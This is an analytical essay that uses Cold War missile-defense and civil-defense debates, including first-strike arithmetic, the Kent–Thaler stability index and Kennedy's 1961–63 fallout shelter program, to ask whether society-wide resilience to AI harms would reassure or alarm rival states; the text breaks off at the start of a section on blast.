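# Whether Societal Defenses Against AI Stabilize or Provoke: Lessons from Missile Defense and Civil Defense

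## Mutual vulnerability and the question about AI

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other from attacking mainly by threatening to retaliate, because neither could reliably stop nuclear weapons already in flight. Many strategists concluded that an effective defense, whether missile interceptors or fallout shelters, might make war more likely because the country that had it would have less to fear from starting one. The defense could also look to the other side like preparation for a first strike. Other strategists thought these concerns were exaggerated, and the two camps argued for decades.

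AI has revived the argument over whether defenses stabilize or provoke. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urges governments and companies to prepare society for harmful uses of AI, for example with better defenses against hacking and with redundancy in critical infrastructure. Such measures are not weapons, but a country that AI-enabled attacks could no longer hurt would have less reason to show restraint. Would a rival that noticed this feel reassured, or would it see the measures as preparation for a bid for dominance?

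### How deterrence came to rest on retaliation

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the belief, held by most Western commentators in the late 1950s, that general war had become pointless once both sides had nuclear weapons. He took as an example the writer Richard Rovere's argument that attacking America would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would arrive, but Wohlstetter put the chance of a given bomber surviving the opening attack at about one in a million, even with the ten aircraft at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters. He added that even if all ten bombs got through, a quite modest civil defense could keep the damage to cities within tolerable limits.

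He argued that deterrence comes from "a capability to strike second". He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate through years of peace at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the enemy's attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Because of the last two hurdles, a rival's defenses can weaken a deterrent without damaging any bombers or missiles on the ground.

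A *second-strike force* consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and remain available to retaliate. When both sides have a large enough force, they are in *mutual vulnerability*, meaning each can devastate the other even after being attacked first. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, turned the American half of this condition into a planning standard called "assured destruction", which his "Mutual Deterrence" speech defined as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after a surprise first strike. In *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, a memorandum to President Johnson published by the National Security Archive, McNamara (1964) conceded that there was no precise answer to how much damage was enough, but suggested the loss of 55 million people and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. Any offensive weapons beyond that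 requirement had to be justified by their ability to limit damage to the United States.

"Damage limiting" covered both defensive and offensive forces. An American planning document at the National Security Archive lists interceptor aircraft, anti-missile defenses and fallout shelters under this heading, along with the missiles and bombers that would hit Soviet weapons before launch. For an American planner, these were all ways to save American lives, but a Soviet planner reading the list would have seen shelters grouped with weapons for attacking the Soviet deterrent.

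### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, compared a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages, with each side's population as the hostages. He accepted the grim implication that weapons that can kill civilians but cannot reach the enemy's missiles are more reassuring, because they give neither side an incentive to strike first. He also argued that enemies, even if they do not trust each other, share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, since that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it equally.

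This line of thought produced two standards for judging weapons. *Crisis stability* means that neither side is under strong pressure to attack first during a confrontation. *Arms-race stability* means that neither side is under strong pressure to answer the other's programs by building more weapons. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, prefers narrower versions that count only the pressure that comes from fear of the other side's first use of nuclear weapons. He treats the two as one reaction at different speeds. A frightened state can raise its alert level within hours, as China's defense minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 for fear of a Soviet nuclear attack. It can move existing missiles within months, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did when he sent them to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike. It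 can build new forces over years.

The narrow version is more useful for judging defenses. States also build weapons for prestige, or because a ministry or a manufacturer wants them, so a rival that expanded its arsenal after an American defense program may not have been responding to the program.

Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter, whose earlier paper had done much to start the discussion, objected in 1988 that the idea treats war as the product of a misunderstanding about who is about to attack. David Yost later argued, similarly, that governments do not go to war because of the characteristics of their missile forces. Acton agrees that the main causes of conflict are political, but replies that advocates of stability never claimed otherwise. They were concerned with the moment when relations have already broken down and each side wonders whether waiting is safe. The reply is a good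 one, but it implies that a shelter program cannot start a war by itself and can at most make a bad crisis worse.

The superpowers may also never have settled for mutual vulnerability. Milne (2017), in a dissertation on two nuclear rivalries, argues that a state can either accept mutual vulnerability as lasting and merely keep its second-strike force secure, or look for capabilities that would make nuclear war more tolerable. In its account of Green's book, *Book Review Roundtable The Revolution that Failed* treats the large changes in both arsenals during the 1970s as evidence of continuing competition. If that is right, both superpowers were vulnerable but kept trying to change that.

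### Kinds of defense

*Active defense* stops an attack on its way, and *passive defense* reduces the harm it does. Defenses also differ in what they protect. *City defense* protects people and the economy, while *force defense* protects the weapons needed for retaliation. Either kind can be active or passive.

| | City defense | Force defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Active** | Interceptor missiles around a capital | Interceptor missiles around a field of missile silos |
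| **Passive** | Fallout shelters for the population | Silos strong enough to withstand a nearby explosion |

Cold War stability theorists considered the measures in the left-hand column more dangerous than those in the right, even though they save civilians and so seem more innocent.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the fullest account of why in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. Jervis observed that this is rare in private life, where people can put bars on their windows without threatening anyone but burglars, but common between states. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid the coasts and cut off the trade of any other maritime country, whatever Britain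 intended.

Two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, which Jervis split into two questions. One is whether it costs more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. The answer mostly affects arms races. The other is whether a state is better off striking or absorbing the other side's blow with the forces it already has. This answer mostly affects crises. The second variable is whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbors, and it gets some warning when a neighbor starts buying offensive weapons. Combining the variables gives four worlds, and Jervis offered a nuclear illustration of each.

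| Advantage | Can others tell offense from defense? | Result | Nuclear illustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offense | No | Doubly dangerous | Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles |
| Defense | No | Security dilemma, but both sides' needs may be compatible | Both rely on well-protected land missiles |
| Offense | Yes | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Both rely on missile submarines, and submarine hunting works well |
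| Defense | Yes | Doubly stable | Both rely on missile submarines, and submarine hunting works poorly |

Jervis accepted the general view that no defense against nuclear weapons was possible, but he thought secure retaliation produced the same benefits as a strong defense. Both sides could have it at once, it was cheap (the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring direct attack), and it removed the reason to strike first. This reverses the usual labels of offense and defense. A missile that can only destroy cities counts as defensive, because its owner can credibly threaten to use it only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies. A system that protects cities counts as offensive, because a state whose population is no longer hostage could try to change the status quo. Jervis applied this to passive city defenses as well as active ones, but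 he considered hardening missile sites purely defensive. The same logic led some arms controllers to oppose anti-missile systems around cities while favoring them around missile fields.

Earlier in the same article, however, Jervis argued that states that are hard to destroy make better neighbors, which matters a good deal for AI. A resilient state can tolerate a rival's cheating for a while. It has time to find out what an ambiguous move means, so it need not arm or attack at the first sign of trouble. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could be relaxed about upheavals on the Continent that Austria, with strong powers on its borders, felt it had to suppress.

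Jervis warned that a state that becomes invulnerable by growing more powerful than the rest can safely exploit them, because they have little they can threaten in order to make it behave well. He thought the best case was a state that could survive another's bad faith but would still suffer heavily, over time, if cooperation collapsed. Its invulnerability would then be "mostly passive" and could not menace anyone. But even very passive defenses may threaten others if an aggressive state builds them. Jervis cited Churchill's report that in 1936 Germany's foreign minister expected fortifications in the west to change the foreign policies of Central European countries, because France could then no longer march into Germany to help them.

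So under this theory, whether protection is destabilizing depends on how much vulnerability remains and on what being safer would allow the protected state to do.

### What resilience to AI would consist of

*Societal resilience* here means a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from attacks or accidents involving AI. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt, but they have similar measures in mind. They distinguish adaptation from attempts to control which AI systems exist and who can use them. Adaptation takes the available systems as given and tries to reduce the harm that results from their use. A society can *avoid* a harmful use by making it harder or more costly, *defend* against it so that the attempt fails, or *remedy* the consequences if it succeeds.

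One of their examples is a criminal who uses a language model to write deceptive emails, hoping to get into a company's computers. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. Its defenses can include staff training, software that flags suspect messages, and a rule that opening sensitive files needs a colleague's approval. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the servers make the stolen files less valuable. For attacks on critical infrastructure, they list AI-assisted cyber defense, networks for sharing information, spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. A fuller national program would add disease surveillance, to catch an engineered pathogen while an outbreak is still small, and offline backups of the records that banks, hospitals and ministries need to operate.

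In Cold War terms, nearly all of this is city defense, and much of it is passive. The attackers in these two examples are a criminal and a non-state group. But a power grid that recovers quickly from a terrorist attack also recovers quickly from an attack by a foreign government, so rival states have a reason to care.

### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

The strength of that interest depends on what a rival thinks AI can do for the leading country. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Arguments for expecting one usually start with *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI systems able to do AI research could speed up their own improvement, so that a lead of some months would widen. The leader could then apply an enormous supply of expert labor to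 breaking into its rivals' networks, tracking their submarines and designing interceptors that work. If it succeeded at all this, the result would be the third of Jervis's nuclear worlds, or something worse, and a second-strike force would no longer protect the country that had fallen behind.

The first of two main grounds for doubt is that a lead may not last. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and note that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Models can also leak or be stolen. The figures show how fast followers reach an old level of performance, but they are weak evidence of how far the leader is ahead of the runner-up at any given moment.

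The second doubt is whether greater intelligence would translate into military power. Weapons have to work outside the laboratory, and early expectations of them have often been wrong. Wohlstetter reported that the estimated cost of one missile rose more than fiftyfold between 1949 and 1957. Defenders can also respond. Jervis thought that a state could offset a rival's spending on a first-strike capability by spending much less on protecting its own retaliatory force. If even a modest part of that force survived, the leader in AI would still face unacceptable retaliation.

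Nobody can settle this dispute in advance, and a worried government would not wait for an answer. Jervis stressed that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel. A government has little reason to mind its rival's backups and vaccine plants if it thinks a decisive advantage is impossible, but if it thinks one is possible and close, it may see the same backups as removing an obstacle to the rival gaining it.

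A rival state may worry more about *project protection*, the defense of AI data centers, models and staff, than about the defense of society. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed balance in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, a state is restrained because its data centers are vulnerable. Protecting them could weaken that restraint. A guarded data center resembles a hardened missile silo, which the nuclear analogy suggests is harmless, but the silo holds the means of retaliation, while the data center may hold the means of gaining a decisive advantage. The two kinds of protection also overlap in practice, because a more robust grid keeps both hospitals and data centers running. The question about AI is therefore whether protecting a society would calm or alarm a rival, and whether the rival could tell that protection apart from the protection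 of an AI project.

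## How a defense can raise or lower the incentive to strike first

Cold War theorists generally thought that defending missile bases reduced the incentive to strike first, while defending cities increased it. A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two hostile states each keep 1,000 warheads for use against the other's cities. Each also has other weapons that could attack the other's bases, and using them in a first strike would cut the victim's 1,000 warheads to 100. Each warhead that reaches a city counts as one hit, and all hits are equally bad.

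With no defenses, the side that strikes first suffers 100 hits and the side struck first suffers 1,000. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 0.10, and a lower ratio means a stronger incentive to strike first. Both sides could build shields over their cities, each able to stop 90 warheads, or they could leave the cities open and protect their bases instead, so that 600 warheads survive a first strike.

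| | Hits on the side that strikes first | Hits on the side struck first | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defenses | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| City shields that stop 90 warheads | 10 | 910 | 0.011 |
| Protected bases | 600 | 1,000 | 0.60 |

The ratio determines how likely an enemy attack must seem before a leader does better by striking first. Suppose he cares only about hits on his own country and thinks the enemy will attack with probability *p* if he waits. He expects *p* times 1,000 hits if he waits and 100 if he strikes, so striking first is better for him once *p* passes 10 percent. With the city shields, the threshold drops to about 1 percent, and a false alarm might raise his estimate of *p* that far. With protected bases, the threshold rises to 60 percent.

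Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general who became a nuclear analyst, argued in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, that in a crisis Soviet leaders might compare their losses from attacking first with their losses from going second, multiplied by the chance that the Americans would attack. American leaders would be making the same calculation. If both sides expected to lose much more by going second, each side's fear would increase the other's. Planners usually compared the Soviet Union's losses from attacking with its losses in peace, which are zero, so deterrence always looked secure to them.

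### Why a leaky shield helps the attacker most

Each city shield stops 90 warheads, whoever strikes first. The attacker destroys all but 100 of the victim's warheads on the ground, so its shield stops nine-tenths of the retaliation. The victim faces all 1,000 of the attacker's warheads, and its shield stops less than a tenth of them. Striking first still spares a country 900 hits, as it did without shields, but the attacker now has much less to fear from retaliation because it would take 10 hits instead of 100.

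This result depends on the shield having a fixed capacity, as a stock of interceptors does. If it instead stopped 90 percent of whatever arrived, the attacker would suffer 10 hits and the victim 100, and the ratio would stay at 0.10. Fallout shelters are closer to this second case, because a shelter that has protected its occupants from one cloud of fallout can still protect them from the next. So shelters need not increase the advantage of striking first over striking second. But they do reduce the harm a country would suffer in a war, and a rival could reasonably worry about that too.

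Near-perfect shields would weaken the incentive to strike first. If each side could stop 990 warheads, the attacker would suffer no hits and the victim 10. The ratio of the attacker's hits to the victim's would be zero, which looks like the worst possible score, but going first would save only 10 hits instead of 900. A leader would have to be very sure that an attack was coming, and that his shield would work, to start a nuclear war for so small a gain. Weaker shields are dangerous over a wide range. A shield that stops 100 warheads already spares the attacker completely, and one that stops 500 still leaves the victim with 500 hits. Countries building near-perfect shields would have to pass through this range, probably over many years.

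### The Kent–Thaler index

Analysts began trying to quantify the danger of surprise attack in the 1950s. *Stability* (1958), a secret American paper on how to judge inspection schemes, used a mathematical model of surprise attacks and retaliation. Kent and his colleague David Thaler published the best-known index in *First-Strike Stability* (1989), a report from RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military. Kent used "first-strike stability" to mean the part of crisis stability that depends on the forces themselves. He left out stress, bad information and misjudged intentions, which he did not think anyone could quantify.

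The index starts from the cost of a nuclear war to each side:

Cost = share of own value destroyed + 0.3 × (1 − share of rival's value destroyed)

"Value" covers population, war industry, the national leadership and the forces that a country could send abroad. The second term assumes that a government at war also minds leaving its enemy intact, though less than it minds being hurt. Kent chose the weight of 0.3, and the method works with other weights. If both sides lose 70 percent of their value, each bears a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. For each side, the analyst then divides the cost of striking first by the cost of going second, and multiplies the two ratios together:

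Index = (cost first ÷ cost second, United States) × (cost first ÷ cost second, Soviet Union)

The index equals one if neither side can reduce its losses by striking first. It falls to zero if either side can eliminate its losses by striking first, which requires it to suffer no damage while destroying everything the other side values.

Applying the index to the invented example requires an assumption about damage. The simplest is that 1,000 hits destroy all of a country's value and that fewer hits destroy a proportional share.

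| Both sides have | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defenses | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.006 |
| City shields that stop 90 | 0.037 | 1.207 | 0.0009 |
| City shields that stop 500 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.035 |
| City shields that stop 990 | 0.297 | 0.310 | 0.92 |
| Protected bases | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.29 |

The index ranks the three original cases in the same order as the simple ratio. It also gives near-perfect shields a high score, but only because of the weight of 0.3. When shields stop nearly everything, almost all of either side's loss comes from failing to hurt the enemy, and that loss hardly depends on who strikes first. With a weight of zero, the index would be zero for every city shield that stops 100 warheads or more. The weight also explains why shields that stop 500 warheads score better than no defenses, even though the attacker would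 escape unharmed and the victim would lose half of what it values. Near-perfect shields do seem safer than leaky ones, but the better reason to think so is that so little damage would depend on who struck first.

Assuming that damage is proportional to hits also makes the example look more unstable than real forces were. In Kent's model, the first weapons hit the most valuable targets and each later one adds less damage, so that 2,000 weapons could destroy about 80 percent of what the United States valued but only about 55 percent of the more dispersed Soviet total. A retaliation by 100 warheads would therefore do far more than a tenth of the damage done by 1,000, and a shield that lets ten warheads through protects a country less well than the number of hits suggests. Kent normally used the index only to compare one set of forces with another and attached little meaning to a single score.

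### What the index implied for the superpowers

Without missile defenses, the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s scored well on first-strike stability because each side had enough weapons that would survive an attack. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) warned that merely cutting the number of weapons could make things worse, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the totals. Kent considered it stabilizing to send submarines to sea and put bombers on alert early in a crisis, even though this looks like preparation for war, because it leaves the enemy with less to gain from a first strike. In the example, this corresponds to raising the number of surviving warheads from 100 to 600.

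Kent and Randall DeValk examined what would happen if both superpowers built nationwide missile defenses, and distinguished two kinds of safety. A country has "assured survival" if its defense can stop everything the other side has. It has "conditional survival" if its defense can stop only the weapons the other side would have left after being attacked, which means the country can survive a nuclear war only by striking first.

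They illustrated this with hypothetical forces in which the United States had 5,000 missile warheads, the Soviet Union had 7,000, and each side could intercept 3,800. If the United States struck first, the Soviet defense would stop all 1,500 American warheads accurate enough to destroy missile silos. The whole Soviet force would survive to retaliate, and 3,200 of its warheads would get through. If the Soviet Union struck first, 1,200 of its 5,000 silo-killing warheads would get through and reduce the American land-based force from 2,000 warheads to 800. The United States could then retaliate with those 800 and another 3,000 from submarines at sea, but the Soviet defense would stop all 3,800.

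Two identical shields would have had opposite effects because the Soviet Union had more warheads that could destroy silos and the United States kept a larger share of its missile warheads in submarines. The calculation leaves out bombers, which missile defenses cannot stop. Given the forces of the 1980s, Kent and DeValk found that the United States would have had to build missile defenses at nearly twice the Soviet rate to avoid a situation in which the Soviet Union could survive only by striking first. An American lead that large would hardly have reassured Soviet leaders, even if an American analyst could show that it made them less likely to attack.

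Kent and Thaler calculated the index for many combinations of defenses and found a "sinkhole" of low stability when both sides had middling defenses, with the United States able to intercept roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union roughly 2,000 to 5,000. Kent recalled showing the chart to a senior official of the organization that ran President Reagan's missile defense program. The official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed near the middle, where the index was lowest.

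The scores were high again where both sides had strong defenses, and also where only one did. A country with the only good shield suffers little whether it strikes first or second, and its rival suffers terribly either way, so neither gains much by hurrying. This correctly answers Kent's question, but most governments would have broader concerns. A state whose rival has the only shield may have no reason to launch a surprise attack but still have to give way in every dispute. Jervis's warning about invulnerable states exploiting the rest applies here. The index does not capture that problem or the temptation to attack while the shield is still being built.

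### Are good defenses worth having?

Many critics of missile defense in the 1980s argued that it would not work. In his 1984 article "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad", the political scientist Charles Glaser instead assumed for the sake of argument that both superpowers could build highly effective defenses, and asked whether they would then be safer than under mutual vulnerability. He concluded that they might well not be.

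Glaser's central reason was that a perfect defense might not stay perfect. If each side can land 1,000 warheads on the other, a discovery that lets one of them land 20 more changes nothing important, but if neither can land any, the same discovery lets one country destroy twenty cities while the other cannot retaliate. Each side would work hard to find a way through the other's shield and would fear that the other was about to succeed first. Mistakes and surprises are less dangerous under mutual vulnerability because both sides have many more weapons than they need. Glaser also argued that nuclear weapons discourage conventional war, since any war between nuclear powers might escalate, and that such wars could become more common if nuclear weapons no longer worked.

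This partly contradicts Kent and DeValk, who concluded that mutual assured survival, like mutual assured destruction, could be stable both in a crisis and in an arms competition. But their index measures the stability of a given pair of forces, while Glaser asked how long the pair would last. His argument on that point is stronger, at least if relations remain hostile, because a state without a working deterrent has an obvious reason to seek one.

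Supporters of defense objected, in Kent's account, that deterrence left American survival dependent on Soviet perceptions and restraint, and they thought it better to rely on a capability that the United States controlled. They argued that a defense reduces what an attacker can hope to gain and limits the harm if deterrence fails. Protecting bases plainly reduces the attacker's expected gain. A city shield can do the same against a small attack, since an enemy that fires 50 warheads at a shield able to stop 90 achieves nothing. The same shield would stop 50 warheads launched by accident or by a rogue commander, which a threat of retaliation cannot prevent.

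A rough calculation shows how well a defense must work to justify the risk of provoking an attack. Expected harm is the number of warheads that hit multiplied by the probability of attack. For a country that never intends to strike first, a shield that stops 90 of 1,000 warheads reduces the hits from a full attack to 910. The shield therefore leaves the country worse off if it raises the probability of attack by more than about a tenth, for example from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. A shield that stopped 990 would be worth having even if an attack became ninety times as likely, provided that it kept working. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and supporters and critics of defense mainly disagreed about how nervous the other side was and how well the technology would perform.

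Very limited defenses were easier to agree on. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that nationwide missile defense by either superpower, in competition with the other's offensive forces, would generally erode first-strike stability. But they thought a limited level of defense might handle accidental launches, unauthorized launches and attacks by third countries without undermining the superpowers' deterrents. The first phase of the planned American system seemed to them to exceed that level.

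### Shelters as signals

The analysis so far considers only how a defense changes the number of warheads that arrive. A rival also draws conclusions from a defense about the government that pays for it. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) complained that analysts often overlook how a military policy affects an adversary's basic goals and its view of the defender's resolve, and so recommend the wrong kind of policy.

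The basic idea in the study of signals is that a bluffer can easily make a verbal threat, so a government that wants others to believe its threat should do something that a bluffer would find too costly. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted such actions by when the government bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. A government bears *sunk costs* immediately and cannot recover them. It bears *installment costs* later, whatever happens, as with the upkeep of a base abroad. It bears *tied-hands costs* only if it backs down, as when voters punish a leader for breaking a public promise. It bears *reducible costs* at the outset but can offset them later if it carries out its threat.

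Quek used civil defense as an example of reducible costs. Shelters cost money now and may do little to help an army win, but they reduce the damage a war would do to the country. A government that does not expect to fight gets nothing back for the expense, so building shelters suggests that it is prepared to carry out its threat. Quek quotes General Carl Spaatz, a former chief of staff of the US Air Force, who made the same inference about the Soviet Union when he said that its shelter-building could be "one of the most significant indicators of its intentions".

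Quek tested the four kinds of signal by giving short scenarios to 1,707 American adults in December 2017. In the scenarios, Country X threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from disputed territory, and the threat has a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each participant saw one kind of signal at one level of cost and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of signal | Credibility at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
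| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more credible even when the cost was low. If that carries over to real governments, a modest shelter program could convey more resolve than its budget suggests. But the scenario did not mention shelters or nuclear weapons. Country X got back everything it had paid if it fought, whereas a country that builds shelters and then fights a nuclear war does not recover what it spent. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, who had no intelligence reports and nothing at stake.

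Real crises are harder to interpret. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base. Soviet military intelligence later reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek counts both as reducible costs, and notes that the hospital report reached Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement. But the same batch of intelligence included reports that US forces had gone to a higher alert and that an invasion of Cuba might be close, so the hospital report may have made little difference.

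Applying the theory to nuclear shelters also raises a problem that an ordinary border dispute does not. In Quek's pure case, the signal changes only the sender's costs of war and not the balance of power, so it may communicate resolve with less risk of war than a military buildup would. But nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to make war costly. A shelter program that worked would reduce the sender's costs and so show resolve by weakening the rival's deterrent. A rival that believed the signal would also see that its deterrent had weakened.

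Shelters can also signal resolve either to defend or to attack. A rival that believes the country building them wants only to keep what it has will conclude that it should leave that country alone, but one that already suspects an attack will see the shelters as confirmation. The experiments measured whether people believed a threat, not whether Country Z would back down, arm itself or strike first.

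Reassurance is harder to signal than resolve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) used Quek's four categories to examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. It found that signals that only convey information would have difficulty doing this, because an aggressive government might gain so much from such a lead that it would make the sacrifices a signal required, behave well and wait. Intentions can also change once a country has the power to act on them. A government that wants to reassure a rival about its defenses faces the same difficulty, since the rival has to judge what the protected country would do in a future crisis, perhaps under different leaders.

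### Four questions to ask of any defense

Arithmetic and signaling theory together suggest what to look for in an actual program, whether the threat comes from missiles or from AI.

1. What did the defense protect? In the example, protecting bases and protecting cities pushed the ratio in opposite directions. Many real programs did some of both, and an official label is not enough to settle which mattered more.

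2. How well could it work? The answer has to cover a weakened retaliation as well as a full attack, since a system that would be useless against the second might be quite good against the first. It also has to include what the rival could reasonably have expected at the time, because governments respond to forecasts, and a program that later failed may still have frightened someone.

3. What did the rival say and do? A government may denounce a defense that it does not fear, to embarrass the other side or win a concession, and it may play down one that it does fear. Budgets, deployments and private deliberations are better evidence than speeches, although a public protest followed by expensive countermeasures deserves to be taken seriously.

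4. What else explains the rival's conduct? A missile that enters service three years after a defense program begins may have been on the drawing board for ten. If the rival's buildup started before the defense, or continued at the same pace after the defense was canceled, then the defense was probably not the main cause.

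## Kennedy's fallout shelters, 1961–1963

Before 1961, the federal government mostly left civil defense to the states and to citizens. In 1957, a government committee recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters, but President Eisenhower declined. Blanchard (1986), in *American Civil Defense 1945-1984*, a history published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, explains that Eisenhower wanted a balanced budget and was trying to ease tensions with the Soviet Union, an effort that a large shelter program might have undermined. The worry that shelters could provoke a rival therefore predates Kennedy's program, which made it a public issue.

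Kennedy began the fallout shelter program in May 1961 with *Urgent National Needs* (Kennedy, 1961), a message to Congress that proposed finding shelter space in existing buildings, adding it to new ones, and putting the Secretary of Defense in charge. Khrushchev was then threatening to end Western rights in West Berlin. On July 25, Kennedy asked for about $3.45 billion in extra defense spending in a speech to the nation, *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (Kennedy, 1961). Only 6 percent of this, $207 million, was for civil defense, to mark shelters, stock them with food and water, and improve air-raid warnings. But the same speech announced a larger army, higher draft calls and a delay in retiring bombers, so Soviet listeners had some reason to see the shelters as part of a military buildup.

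He also promised to tell every citizen how to protect his family, which frightened many people. The next day, according to the magazine American Heritage, he asked for $10 million to develop a plug-in household alarm that would go off when Soviet missiles were on their way. Salesmen offered backyard shelters of doubtful quality. The "shelter mania" disturbed Kennedy, and officials soon shifted their emphasis from family shelters to public ones.

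### What Congress paid for

Congress supported the program while the Berlin crisis lasted. Blanchard gives these figures:

| Budget year | Kennedy's request | Response in Congress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 (supplement) | $207.6 million | Approved in full |
| 1963 | $695 million | Cut to roughly half of the previous year's appropriation |
| 1964 | $346.9 million | Cut to $87.8 million by a House subcommittee |

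Much of the 1963 request was for subsidies to schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions that built public shelters, but Congress did not authorize the subsidies. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the money, thought shelters were a waste. He liked to repeat what the mayor of Hamburg had told him after the Second World War, that the best place to be during a bombing raid was outdoors. Members of Congress also noticed that Kennedy's enthusiasm had cooled.

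The Cuban missile crisis revived interest in shelters for a while. In September 1963 the House voted to authorize the subsidies after long hearings. Most of the responsible subcommittee had been skeptical or opposed when the hearings began. Thomas remained opposed, saying, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." His subcommittee's bill also prohibited further spending on surveying and stocking existing shelters. The Senate never passed the subsidies.

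Under Kennedy, the program mostly consisted of finding suitable basements and putting supplies in some of them. By his death in November 1963, surveyors had found space for 110 million people, more than twice what they had expected. Owners had agreed to the use of 70 million of these spaces, and the government had stocked 14 million. The eventual aim was space for 180 million people, so the stocked shelters could hold about 8 percent of that number.

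### Insurance or a more credible threat

Kennedy defended shelters on modest grounds. He told Congress that civil defense could not deter a nuclear attack, because only a retaliatory force that the enemy could not destroy would do that. Shelters were unnecessary for deterrence if the United States had such a force, and they could not make up for the lack of one. But deterrence depends on rational decisions, and he saw shelters as insurance because a war might start through miscalculation, accident or madness.

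This is a good argument for having shelters, but it does not answer the charge that they were provocative. Kennedy was discussing whether shelters would prevent a Soviet attack, while Soviet leaders had more reason to ask whether shelters would make an American attack more likely.

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist who had worked at RAND, made a more ambitious case. In August 1961 he led a panel of experts who testified to a House subcommittee on how shelters would affect strategy, how many people would die in attacks of different sizes, and how the country might recover. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* argued that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others and that preparation could determine which kind a country suffered. Losing ten million people would be a catastrophe, but much less of one than losing a hundred million. He told *Time* magazine that civil defense could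 save millions of lives and might be crucial to the survival of Western institutions.

Kahn also thought that shelters would make American threats more credible. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. A president who expected most Americans to die in the Soviet reply would probably not keep that promise, and Soviet leaders could work this out. If shelters and evacuation could greatly reduce the losses, the threat would be easier to believe. The argument clearly applied to West Berlin, which lay 110 miles inside East Germany and which Western troops could not have held for long.

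Opponents of shelters disagreed among themselves. The House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961), a report by supporters of civil defense, distinguished a "futility school", which thought shelters would not work, from a "too effective" argument. Other critics feared that leaders who expected their people to survive would take greater risks in a crisis, and that an enemy who saw shelters being built would suspect a coming attack. *Time* reported the worry that "shelter rattling" might provoke the Soviet Union.

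Kahn largely agreed with the critics who feared that effective shelters would make leaders bolder, but they disagreed about whether this would be good. Kahn expected a more credible American threat to keep Soviet troops out of Western Europe, while the critics expected both sides to become more likely to start a nuclear war. The charge of provocation is harder to dismiss because one of the best-known advocates of shelters hoped for this effect. Shelters could also be both useless and provocative, since a leader who wrongly believes they work may still become reckless.

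American officials sometimes departed from Kennedy's description of shelters as insurance. Steuart Pittman, who ran the shelter program at the Pentagon, said in Time's *Civil Defense* that it "carries a message" to allies, neutrals and potential enemies. By November 1963, the Department of Defense's *Fallout Shelter Program* (1963) gave the program's main purpose as limiting the damage from large nuclear attacks and preparing for recovery. Insurance and damage limitation can require the same shelters, so a Soviet observer could not have determined the government's purpose from a stocked basement.

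### Why fallout shelters do little against blast

The program was passive city defense, and how much it protected people depended on where they were when the weapons exploded.

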